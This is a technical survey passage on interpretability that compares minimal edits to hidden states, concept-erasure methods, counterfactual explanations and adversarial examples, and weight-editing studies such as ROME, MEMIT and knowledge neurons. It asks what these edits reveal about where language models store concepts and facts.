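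A feature's variance is also a poor guide to its importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two independent features of a list of binary inputs, with one output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the two directions of greatest variance barely reflected the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Under a covariance-weighted measure, changes along the easy feature would look small and changes along the hard feature large, although both features have the same role in the output.

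### Counting changes

Another measure is the number of coordinates an edit changes. In the worked example, (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) each change one coordinate, so they are equally small by this measure. The count also depends on the choice of axes, since a rotation can turn a change to one coordinate into a change to all of them.

Researchers sometimes instead measure an edit's size by how many sparse features it changes. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a long list. This measure is attractive if the features match the variables that the original network uses, but the count depends on the list that the autoencoder happened to learn. Yao and colleagues note that the usual sparsity penalty stays the same only if one reorders the features or flips their signs.

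For weight edits, a common measure of size is the rank of ΔW. Rank doesn't depend on the coordinates, but it doesn't measure magnitude, because b aᵀ has rank one however long b is. ROME accounts for both by finding a rank-one edit that is also small in a covariance-weighted sense.

The number of heads or layers edited is easier to interpret because the architecture defines these units, but a slight adjustment counts as much as a complete replacement.

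### Measuring an edit by its effects

An edit can also count as small if it barely changes the model's predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the token probabilities before and after the edit. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to penalise edits to the final hidden state, because edits of equal length can have very different effects on these probabilities. For a short edit, the divergence is about half the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, with each token weighted by its probability before the edit. An edit that raises every score by the same amount has zero divergence, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

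Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend this measure to earlier layers. They approximate the divergence by ½ d · Gd, where the matrix G combines the sensitivity of the token probabilities to the final state with the sensitivity of the final state to the edited one. If q is the readout direction for a concept at the edited layer, the edit that changes the concept score by t at the lowest cost is

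d = t G⁺q / (q · G⁺q)

where G⁺ is the inverse of G, or its nearest equivalent if G has none. This is the covariance-weighted formula with G⁺ in place of S, and it reduces to the Euclidean formula if G is the identity matrix. In GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, G was nowhere near the identity. Its eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude, so two edits of equal length could differ in cost by a factor of over a million.

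Wang and colleagues tested the measure by steering verb forms, for example from "run" to "runs". They compared edits that changed the target concept by the same amount and recorded how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens shifted. Replacing G with the identity increased this side effect by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers, and at the deepest layer tested the difference was no longer significant.

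These results support the claim that an edit can be chosen to change little else, at least in the next-token predictions. They don't show whether the edit works through the mechanism the network normally uses. In the worked example, z is the only output, so every edit that raises it by 1 has the same effect on the output and is therefore the same size by this measure. FishBack's rule breaks such ties by choosing the edit with the smallest Euclidean length, which is again (0.2, 0.4).

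### Methods that build minimality in

Some methods provably make the smallest possible change. They fit one rule to a whole dataset of labeled hidden states, and the condition that the edited states must meet involves those labels rather than the network's output.

The best known is least-squares concept erasure, from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. It removes a concept so that no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess could. Belrose and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every label. For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference between the two averages and μ the overall average. The LEACE rule is then

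r(h) = h − k δ, with k = δ · S⁻¹(h − μ) / (δ · S⁻¹δ).

The number k measures how strongly the state expresses the concept. LEACE computes k with a filter, S⁻¹δ, but it moves the state along δ, the average difference between the two groups. Earlier methods used the same direction for both steps, on the assumption that the nearest point after erasure must lie at a right angle.

Of all affine rules (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that equalise the averages, this one makes the smallest mean squared change under every inner product. When we only had to raise z, a change to one coordinate could substitute for a change to another, and which change was smaller depended on the inner product. Equalising the averages places a separate requirement on each coordinate, so one change can't substitute for another.

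Erasure is unsuitable for some purposes. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that cannot distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text. The paper instead finds the smallest affine rule that moves the toxic states so that their average matches that of the harmless ones. This rule adds the difference between the averages to every toxic state, which many researchers were already doing. It is also the smallest under any inner product, because the average displacement is fixed and varying the displacement from state to state can only increase its mean square.

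Singh and colleagues derive a second rule, MiMiC, which also matches the covariances. In one dimension, if the toxic states have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the harmless states have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the first rule turns h into h + 3 and MiMiC turns it into 2h + 3. If both groups are Gaussian, MiMiC turns one distribution into the other while minimizing the average squared Euclidean distance that states move. In several dimensions, minimizing a different distance can give a different rule.

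Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, replace one concept with another. If a is the covariance of the hidden states with the label of the source concept, and b their covariance with the label of the target concept, MidSteer uses the rule

r(h) = h + k (b − a), with k = a · S⁻¹(h − μ) / (a · S⁻¹a).

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that this is the smallest affine change, in mean square, that gives the states the covariance with the source label that they previously had with the target label. The proof requires a to be nonzero. If b is zero, the rule is LEACE. They also show that the common practice of removing or reversing a state's component along the difference in means is optimal if the states have mean zero and identity covariance. The Euclidean and covariance-weighted edits agree when the covariance is the identity.

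In an image generator, MidSteer and two alternatives all turned horses into motorcycles when the prompt asked for a horse. The alternatives, which reverse a concept in both directions, also spoiled the motorcycles when the prompt asked for a motorcycle, but MidSteer did not. On Llama-2-7B-chat, MidSteer lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 with almost no effect on unrelated topics. However, this took a change five times as large as the theorem's minimum, so the theorem does not explain the best result.

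None of these proofs involves the layers after the edit. LEACE would give the same rule for a network that relies on the concept and for one that ignores it, if their hidden states were the same up to that point. The theorems establish that an edit disturbs the states as little as possible while achieving a statistical goal. Finding out whether the network uses the concept requires running the remaining layers.

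Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase the distinction between parts of speech at every layer of several language models, then measured how much worse the models predicted text. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random directions had no visible effect. An older method that also removes all linear information, but makes a larger change, raised the loss to 3.24. They note that using only the older method would have led them to overestimate the causal effect of part of speech. LEACE may overestimate it too. Losing part-of-speech information alone should hardly make a model worse than a baseline that ignores context and uses only the frequency of each token, yet this happened in three of the four Pythia models they tested.

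An erased concept can also survive in other forms. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, observe that nonlinear classifiers can readily recover a concept after linear erasure, and the network's later layers are nonlinear too. Even a linear score may still help rank examples by label, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), because equal averages don't imply equal distributions. Simai and colleagues also point out that steering by matching averages and covariances does not guarantee that a particular state ends up where the network would have put it if the concept had been different. Their nonlinear method guarantees this in the ideal case, but only if everything else in the state is statistically independent of the concept.

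The size of an edit can affect which layer a concept seems to matter in. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer at a time in BERT, an older language model. The effect was greatest at layer 6 when they used INLP, an earlier method that removed 360 dimensions, and at layer 11 when they used LEACE, which removed 17.

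## Why do the smallest changes to an input so often mislead?

People can judge a minimal change to an input more easily than one to a hidden state, because they can read the altered loan application or look at the altered photograph. Researchers have studied minimal input changes since about 2014. The smallest change that reverses a loan decision is usually to something the decision depended on, but the smallest change that alters how a model classifies a photograph is usually a pattern too faint to see.

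### The smallest change that would have reversed a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect without describing the model's internals. In their example, a bank refuses someone a loan and tells them that their income was £30,000 and that they would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. To find such an explanation for an input x, a model f and a desired output y′, they solve

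min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

In practice, one solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. (Here λ multiplies the error in the output, not the size of the change.) For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how far people typically lie from the median. Dividing by it makes a change to a widely varying feature cheap, and adding up absolute values favours changes to only a few features.

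One test used a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The goal was to find the smallest change to each student's inputs that would produce an average prediction. With plain squared Euclidean distance, and with race restricted to its two recorded values, one student would have needed a grade average of −1.6 and another 8.4. The suggested distance left every grade average unchanged and altered only the exam scores and, for the Black students, race. For example, one Black student would have received an average prediction if they had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

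This small change revealed a real bias in the network. But Wachter and colleagues point out that while a counterfactual that changes a student's race shows that the prediction for that student depended on race, one that doesn't change it leaves open whether race mattered. Race never appeared in the explanations for white students, even though those explanations came from the same network.

DeepFool, an earlier method for attacking image classifiers, already searched for the smallest change to an image that changes its label. Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They say it is less useful than other counterfactuals partly because attackers choose distance measures that favour tiny changes to many pixels, and partly because the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real ones.

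### Why images behave differently from tables

A calculation shows why the number of features matters. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 1/√n or −1/√n. The smallest Euclidean change that raises the score by 1 moves each feature by 1/√n. With six features, that is 0.41, or two-fifths of each feature's range, which anyone would notice. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so each changes by only 0.0026, about two-thirds of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

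Choosing a distance that favours few changes does not solve the problem. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, cite experiments in which changing a single pixel made a network choose a wrong label for most images. The altered pixel is easy to see but does not explain the network's choice. Browne and Swift also doubt that altered images are "impossible", since some still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed.

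The amount of data matters too. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and that images from different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in training, where the classifier is unreliable. Models of tabular data tend to extrapolate better, and the features depend on one another in simpler ways, so changing one or two features often leaves those dependencies intact.

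Small changes to tabular data can also mislead. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The bank would see this as an attack, but an engineer would learn from it that the model depends on the number of pets.

### What makes a change adversarial

Freiesleben defines an adversarial example as an altered input that a model gets wrong. If a classifier of handwritten digits were perfect, the nearest image to a 3 that it labels differently might be a 9 that resembles the 3. This image is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly.

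Freiesleben adds that a counterfactual has to be the *closest* input with a different label, whereas an attack only has to be close enough. Suppose an applicant would get a loan if their income were higher, and also if their income were higher and their gender were different. If we accept the second change as an explanation, gender will look like a cause even if the model doesn't use it. Minimality removes the unnecessary change in gender, much as Halpern's third condition removes the sneeze from the cause of the fire.

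Browne and Swift argue that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in what their features mean. Income and age mean something to an applicant, whereas the redness of one pixel does not. The features a person would find relevant in a picture are spread across many pixels, so neither a sparse change nor a diffuse one will isolate them. Freiesleben replies that some adversarial attacks change meaningful features and that some counterfactuals for images appear meaningful.

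Freiesleben's definition seems better for identifying attacks, because the pets example is an attack on a meaningful feature. But the definition requires a true label, and Browne and Swift note that a decision about a loan or bail often has no correct answer independent of the decision. Their account is better for predicting whether a person will understand the change.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the algorithms. Let the score be f(x) = w · x + b, let s be the target score, and let m = s − f(x) be the gap. They analyse the search by Wachter and colleagues with squared Euclidean distance and with λ multiplying the distance instead of the error. It changes the input by

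m w / (λ + |w|²)

while DeepFool changes it by −f(x) w / |w|². Another well-known attack, by Carlini and Wagner, changes it by c w for some constant c. All three move the input along w and differ only in how far. If the target is the decision boundary, so that s = 0, the counterfactual approaches DeepFool's solution as λ shrinks to zero. DeepFool's solution is also the smallest Euclidean edit, t w / |w|², with t = −f(x). (Pawelczyk and colleagues give a nonzero λ at which the two solutions coincide, but their derivation drops a factor of 1/λ.)

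For other values of λ, they prove that the distance between the two solutions is at most

‖(m/λ)(I − wwᵀ/(λ + |w|²)) + (f(x)/|w|²) I‖ · |w|

where I is the identity matrix. The bound shrinks as x approaches the decision boundary, but it can be very loose. With w = (1, 2), f(x) = −1, s = 0 and λ = 1, the two changes are (0.17, 0.33) and (0.2, 0.4). They are 0.07 apart, while the bound is about 1.8.

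Pawelczyk and colleagues trained neural networks on data about bail decisions and about incomes, then ranked the features by how a counterfactual search and the attack algorithm DeepFool each changed them. The average rank correlation between the two methods was 0.97 on the bail data and 0.93 on the income data. An attack algorithm therefore makes much the same changes to tabular data as an algorithm designed to explain, so the algorithm cannot be what makes changes to images so uninformative.

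An imperceptible change may still be evidence about how the network works. Freiesleben describes a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that adversarial examples arise from features that predict the label well in the training data but that people do not use. In that case, the faint pattern in a photograph may change a variable that the network uses, and it would be a mistake to assume that we can recognise the network's variables.

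### Searching among realistic images

The usual remedy is to consider only realistic inputs. Real photographs occupy a thin region, called the data manifold, within the space of possible images. Researchers search this region for the point nearest the original image that the classifier labels differently. Nobody can write a formula for the region, so researchers approximate it with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images from a shorter list of numbers called a latent vector.

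Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, use an image generator that someone else has already trained. Their method works roughly as follows.

1. Encode the original image as a latent vector z₀.
2. Train a smoother copy of the classifier, because the gradients of the original are noisy and tend to lead to adversarial changes.
3. Start from a noisy version of z₀. At each step, estimate the latent vector without the noise and decode it into an image.
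4. Compute how to change the latent vector so that the smoother classifier moves towards the target label, subject to a penalty for moving away from z₀.
5. Restore the original values in parts of the image that have hardly changed, so that the edit stays local.
6. Continue until the generator has removed all the noise. For a second explanation, discourage changes to the regions that the first one altered.

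The smoothing in step 2 is needed because realistic images can also be adversarial. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a classifier can have small, unrepresentative fluctuations along the data manifold too, and that a search for the smallest change will exploit them. Relatedly, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that one method for finding realistic counterfactuals and one for finding "natural" adversarial examples solve the same problem if they use the same generator and neither holds any features fixed.

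A generator can also hide what the classifier does. If its latent variables are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and it computes images by a linear rule x = Gz, the images have covariance S = GGᵀ. For a score w · x, the smallest latent change that raises the score by t changes the image by

t GGᵀw / (w · GGᵀw)

which is the covariance-weighted edit. The search therefore shares that edit's weakness: a generator that always changes hair colour and makeup together will change both, even for a classifier that looks only at hair.

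The opposite error, missing a feature the classifier uses, is also possible. Suppose a classifier's score is x₁ + 5x₂, but the generator only produces images in which x₂ is zero. The search can change only x₁, so it misses the feature to which the classifier is five times as sensitive. Real generators restrict the search by design. As Bender and colleagues describe it, passing the classifier's gradient through the generator suppresses the part that points away from realistic images. The resulting image is easier to understand, but some of the structure that makes it so may come from the generator.

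### Tests with a planted shortcut

Researchers can test whether an explanation is right by training a classifier on data with a known flaw. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) did this with three sets of images in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. In the first, the task was to judge the brightness of a square, but the background brightness also predicted the answer in 98% of the training images. In the second, whether a person had blond hair predicted their sex just as often. In the third, the hospital that supplied a tissue sample always predicted whether it contained a tumour. In the test images, the two cues were independent.

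The comparison covered six ways of generating counterfactuals. DAE moves every image in a single direction for each classifier. DiME, ACE and FastDiME follow the classifier's gradient through a generator. SCE, from 2025, adds smoothing. The new method, DiDAE, changes one component at a time in the representation of a separate, pretrained image model and decodes the result.

For each method, Bender and colleagues measured the non-adversarial flip rate, which is the percentage of images for which the edit changed both the classifier's label and that of a second classifier, which they had trained separately to imitate the first. Requiring both labels to change screens out edits that exploit a quirk of one set of weights.

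| Method | Square | Blond hair | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.0 | 53.6 | 41.8 |
| DiME | 8.0 | 19.5 | 49.5 |
| ACE | 1.2 | 25.0 | 19.0 |
| FastDiME | 6.9 | 8.4 | 34.6 |
| SCE | 92.1 | 96.5 | 43.0 |
| DiDAE | 81.9 | 58.9 | 58.3 |

Most of the older methods did badly on the squares, which have only two relevant variables, so using a generator was not enough. A high rate doesn't guarantee a meaningful change, because a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass this test. SCE's changes to faces often consisted of masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face.

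A low rate can also mislead. The flawed classifier uses both hair colour and sex, so when DiDAE correctly changes only one, the other still supports the original label and the prediction flips only about half the time.

Bender and colleagues therefore give more weight to a practical test. They used the counterfactuals to retrain the classifier and measured how much this closed the gap to perfect accuracy. Each combination of label and misleading cue counted equally towards accuracy. On the squares, SCE closed 91% of the gap and DiDAE 77%. On hair colour, DiDAE closed 36% and SCE 23%, even though SCE had a much higher flip rate.

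DiDAE moves a component to the end of the range seen in real images, even if a smaller change would have crossed the decision boundary. Bender and colleagues also don't score methods on how close their images stay to the originals, because that would favor many faint changes over one clear one.

They also tested whether DiDAE could find a shortcut that no one had specified in advance. They trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats on images in which a jet of water indicated the class. Then they ranked 6,144 directions from the pretrained image model by how many images each could relabel. The water jet ranked first. A linear stand-in for the classifier predicted that changing this direction would flip the labels of 444 images. The real classifier changed its label for 109 of the decoded images, and in 92 of those the intended component had also moved the right way. Another direction,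 which would have ranked second by predicted flips alone, had 309 predicted flips but only 4 confirmed ones.

### When acting on one feature changes another

A causal objection to all of these searches comes from research on algorithmic recourse, the study of what a person could do to reverse an automated decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argued in 2021 that the nearest changed input may not correspond to the easiest action, because acting on one feature changes others.

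Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income to twice her savings, both in thousands of pounds, and lends if the total is at least 75. She earns 40 and has savings of 10, so her total is 60. The nearest successful application, measured by the sum of absolute changes, keeps her income at 40 and raises her savings to 17.5, a change of 7.5.

Now suppose she saves three-quarters of any extra income. If she raises her income by 6, her savings rise by 4.5 and her total becomes 46 + 2 × 14.5 = 75. If an extra pound of income is as hard to obtain as an extra pound of savings, raising her income is the easier action. But the new application differs from the old one by 6 + 4.5 = 10.5, so a search for the nearest input would choose the change to savings instead.

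The advice can even fail when a person follows it. Someone advised only to earn more might move to a better-paid job, but that would reset their time with their employer to zero, which the bank may also count.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent, but argue that explanations can help people check their records for mistakes, and mistakes in different entries may well be independent. They also think it unreasonable to expect an accurate causal model from most organisations. These arguments justify using the method to describe the model's decision, but not to advise people on what to change.

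### What carries over to hidden states

When a researcher edits a hidden state at layer 5, the later layers recompute everything that depends on it, just as the applicant's savings respond to her income. This avoids part of the recourse problem, but a search that changed the states at layers 5 and 6 as though they were independent would bring it back.

The warning about unrealistic inputs also applies to edits of hidden states, because an edited state can be unlike any that the network normally produces. The lesson from the law students applies too, since an edit that leaves a variable unchanged does not show that the network ignores that variable.

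Most ways of recognising a misleading change to an image do not work for hidden states. Nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and see that nothing important has changed. A hidden state also has no true label, so we cannot use Freiesleben's definition to decide whether the later layers have processed it incorrectly. Checking the change with a second classifier is harder too, because two classifiers can take the same image as input, but separately trained networks do not share coordinates for their hidden states.

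Browne and Swift hope that hidden states will eventually provide the meaning that pixels lack. They imagine explaining that a network labelled an image "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and that with 0.87 the label would have been "car". To give such an explanation, we would first need to know what the neuron responds to, and they report that neurons with a clear meaning are the exception. Even then, the explanation would not show whether the network normally uses hubcaps to tell cars from buildings.

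The smallest edit is easier to check in hidden states than in images when the input is text. A researcher can often write a second input, such as "The keys to the cabinets" to pair with "The key to the cabinets", and compare the smallest edit with the natural change between the two. Two photographs that differ only in the colour of someone's hair are hard to find, so research on images needs generators.

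## Does a small weight edit that changes a fact show where the fact is stored?

The most thorough tests of whether a small edit shows where a network stores something have used facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first used a method they called causal tracing to search for the places where a network recalls a fact. They then rewrote facts at one of those places with ROME, the rank-one weight edit described earlier. They took ROME's success as evidence that the network stores its facts there.

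### Tracing a fact through the network

Causal tracing runs the network three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the network processes the prompt as usual, and the researcher saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise is strong enough that the network usually loses the answer.
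3. In the restoration run, the researcher adds the noise again but puts back one hidden state from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual.

The tracing effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. If the effect is large, the restored state carried information that the network needed for its answer. This procedure is whole-state patching, with the noisy prompt as the base and the clean prompt as the source.

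Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete correctly. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. The states with large effects were at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, where the network is about to give its answer anyway, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the outputs of ten consecutive middle-layer MLPs at that subject token raised the average to 15.0%, whereas restoring attention outputs at the same token raised it by only 1.6 percentage points. Restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect, which suggests that the network builds up the answer over several layers.

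The noise also hides which subject the prompt is about, so restoring a state might help only by giving later layers that information. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored states while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. So the early states seem to work by supplying the subject to the middle MLPs, while the later ones seem to already contain what those MLPs produced. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not have the same effect.

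This is better evidence for the role of the MLPs than the tracing effects alone. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject at the subject's last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### Writing a new fact with the smallest change

In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at layer 18, near the middle of the layers where they found MLP effects. They treat the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory that takes a key vector k and returns the value Wk. (These keys are unrelated to attention keys.) Editing the model so that it outputs Paris as the Space Needle's location takes three steps.

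1. Find the key. Run the network on several short texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the vectors that W receives at the last token.
2. Find the new value. Search for a vector v that makes "Paris" probable when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the network predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Change W as little as possible so that it returns v when it receives k.

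In the third step, a change is small if it barely alters what the layer returns on ordinary text. Let C be the average of x xᵀ over the vectors x that W receives on such text. (This is their covariance, except that nobody subtracts the mean.) Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 vectors computed on Wikipedia articles. The average squared change in the layer's output is then tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the problem is

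minimise ½ tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) subject to (W + ΔW) k = v.

The gradient of the quantity to minimise is ΔW C. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, it must equal L kᵀ at the minimum, for some column of numbers L. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives ΔW = L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, and putting this into the constraint gives L (kᵀC⁻¹k) = v − Wk. Therefore

W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with L = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Meng and colleagues derive the same formula slightly differently. They assume W is already the best least-squares fit to the key-value pairs it stores, then look for the best fit that also returns v for k.

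Take a layer with two inputs and one output, where W = (1, 0), C = diag(1, 0.1), k = (1, 1) and v = 3. The layer returns 1 for k and has to return 3. Here C⁻¹k = (1, 10) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 11, so L = 2/11 and

W′ = (1, 0) + (2/11)(1, 10) ≈ (1.18, 1.82).

The change with the smallest Euclidean length adds 1 to each weight and gives (2, 1).

| | Before | ROME | Smallest Euclidean change |
|---|---|---|---|
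| Output for the edited key (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Output for a common key (1, 0) | 1 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Output for a rare key (0, 1) | 0 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Average squared change in output | – | 0.36 | 1.1 |

ROME's edit changes the output less for common keys than for rare ones. Changing a weight does the least damage along directions in which the inputs vary little, so the edit uses the inverse of C. The covariance-weighted edit to a hidden state instead moved mostly along directions in which the states vary a lot.

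The formula does not use the location where the network stored the old fact. It depends on W only through the current output Wk, and it would insert the new pair into a matrix of random numbers just as well. ROME needs a key that distinguishes the subject from other subjects, and it needs later layers that respond to v. A layer can meet both conditions without having stored anything about the Space Needle.

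ROME's edits worked when Meng and colleagues tested them on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly every case, and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Because this matched the average result of causal tracing, they concluded that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

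MEMIT, the successor to ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, write its change to a layer as

ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the keys and the columns of R are the missing outputs, v − Wk. MEMIT doesn't insist that every key return exactly its new value. In the worked example, this formula would give an output of 2.83 for k instead of 3.

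### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. But if a successful edit shows where a fact is stored, the match should also hold for individual facts. A fact that tracing places in layer 17 should be easier to rewrite at layer 17 than one that tracing places in layer 5. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

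"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested edits to every fact at nine layers. It measured success as the rise in the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Success averaged more than 96% at every tested layer except the last. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, success had a correlation of −0.13 with the tracing effect, and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

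If nearly every edit succeeds at every layer but one, there is little variation for tracing to explain. Success on paraphrased prompts varied much more, but tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points to the 27.9% of variance explained by the layer. Tracing also added little for the 74 facts that it placed in a few layers, raising the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%.

Perhaps inserting a false fact is the wrong test, since a new fact need not go where the old one was. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems:

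- *Tracing reversal:* make the model give the answer that it gave when the subject was noisy.
- *Fact erasure:* make the true answer less probable.
- *Fact amplification:* make the true answer more probable.
- *Fact forcing:* make the model give the true answer even though the subject is noisy.

They tested each editing problem with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, which adjusts weights by ordinary training. For erasure, tracing added at most 0.3 points to the variance explained in edit success, even though erasing a fact should depend heavily on where it is stored. Tracing added the most, 3.2 points, for fact forcing with fine-tuning at five adjacent layers. Fact forcing is the problem most similar to causal tracing, because both start from a noisy subject.

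Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". If so, a change at one layer can override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If they were right, a successful edit at layer 18 would not show that the old fact had been stored there rather than at layer 15. But the two groups disagree about how interchangeable layers are. Meng and colleagues cite a finding that reordering layers changes a transformer's behaviour very little, while Hase and colleagues cite one that arbitrary swaps do great damage, and so find their own hypothesis surprising.

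More recent work has weakened the case for the middle MLPs as the best place to edit. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites several 2025 studies in which edits to later MLPs and attention modules gave better results than edits to early MLPs. Verma and colleagues say that these methods write to the edited layer, which is not necessarily where the model stores the fact. Other work still conflates the two locations. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the methods as first identifying where the model stores a fact, but defines the "decisive layer" as the one where an intervention steers the output most effectively.

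### What tracing does show

Hase and colleagues themselves defend causal tracing by arguing that it answers a different question from editing. Tracing finds the hidden states that carry information about the answer during a run, while editing finds weights where a change will alter the answer. A state at layer 10 may carry the answer because an MLP at layer 6 added it to the residual stream, so even a perfect trace of hidden states would not show which weights store the fact. Their results therefore don't refute causal tracing, but they do mean that successful editing is not evidence for what tracing found.

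Tracing has been a better guide to which token to edit than to which layer. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and Meng and colleagues found that ROME works best there. Hase and colleagues count this as evidence for tracing, but note that comparing results for individual facts would be stronger evidence than comparing averages.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds support from a different kind of model. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so it might recall facts at a different position than an ordinary language model does. But in two such models, and in two ordinary language models of matching size, tracing and trial edits both pointed to the MLPs in the early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token. This agreement on layers is again between averages, a kind of agreement that Hase and colleagues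 did not dispute.

The rule about the last token has exceptions. For instance, Meng and colleagues found that the decisive token was "Windows" when GPT-2 XL recalled who made Windows Media Player.

### Knowledge neurons and grammar

Dai and colleagues made a more precise claim about storage in 2022, arguing that two to five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, express a given fact. To score a neuron, they raised its activation in steps from zero to its actual value and added up how sensitive the answer's probability was to the activation at each step.

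*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar, using 1,000 sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "those horses". In BERT, the search found only two neurons. The first appeared for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and the second for most combinations with "this" or "that". Setting the first neuron to zero made plural words less probable, including words such as "two" and "several" that the search had not used.

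Editing the neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices, so the rest of the network could nearly always choose the right word without them. This weakens the case that they are a causal variable for grammatical number. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less probable, though that word can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", as well as with the more usual plural. The neuron may therefore respond to which words tend to occur together rather than to number itself. Results for facts were no better. In tests that Niu and colleagues cite, editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

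Niu and colleagues also doubted causal tracing and ROME. They could not see the two separate sites described by Meng and colleagues in traces of grammatical agreement, or in many traces of individual facts. ROME's edits also depended on wording. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

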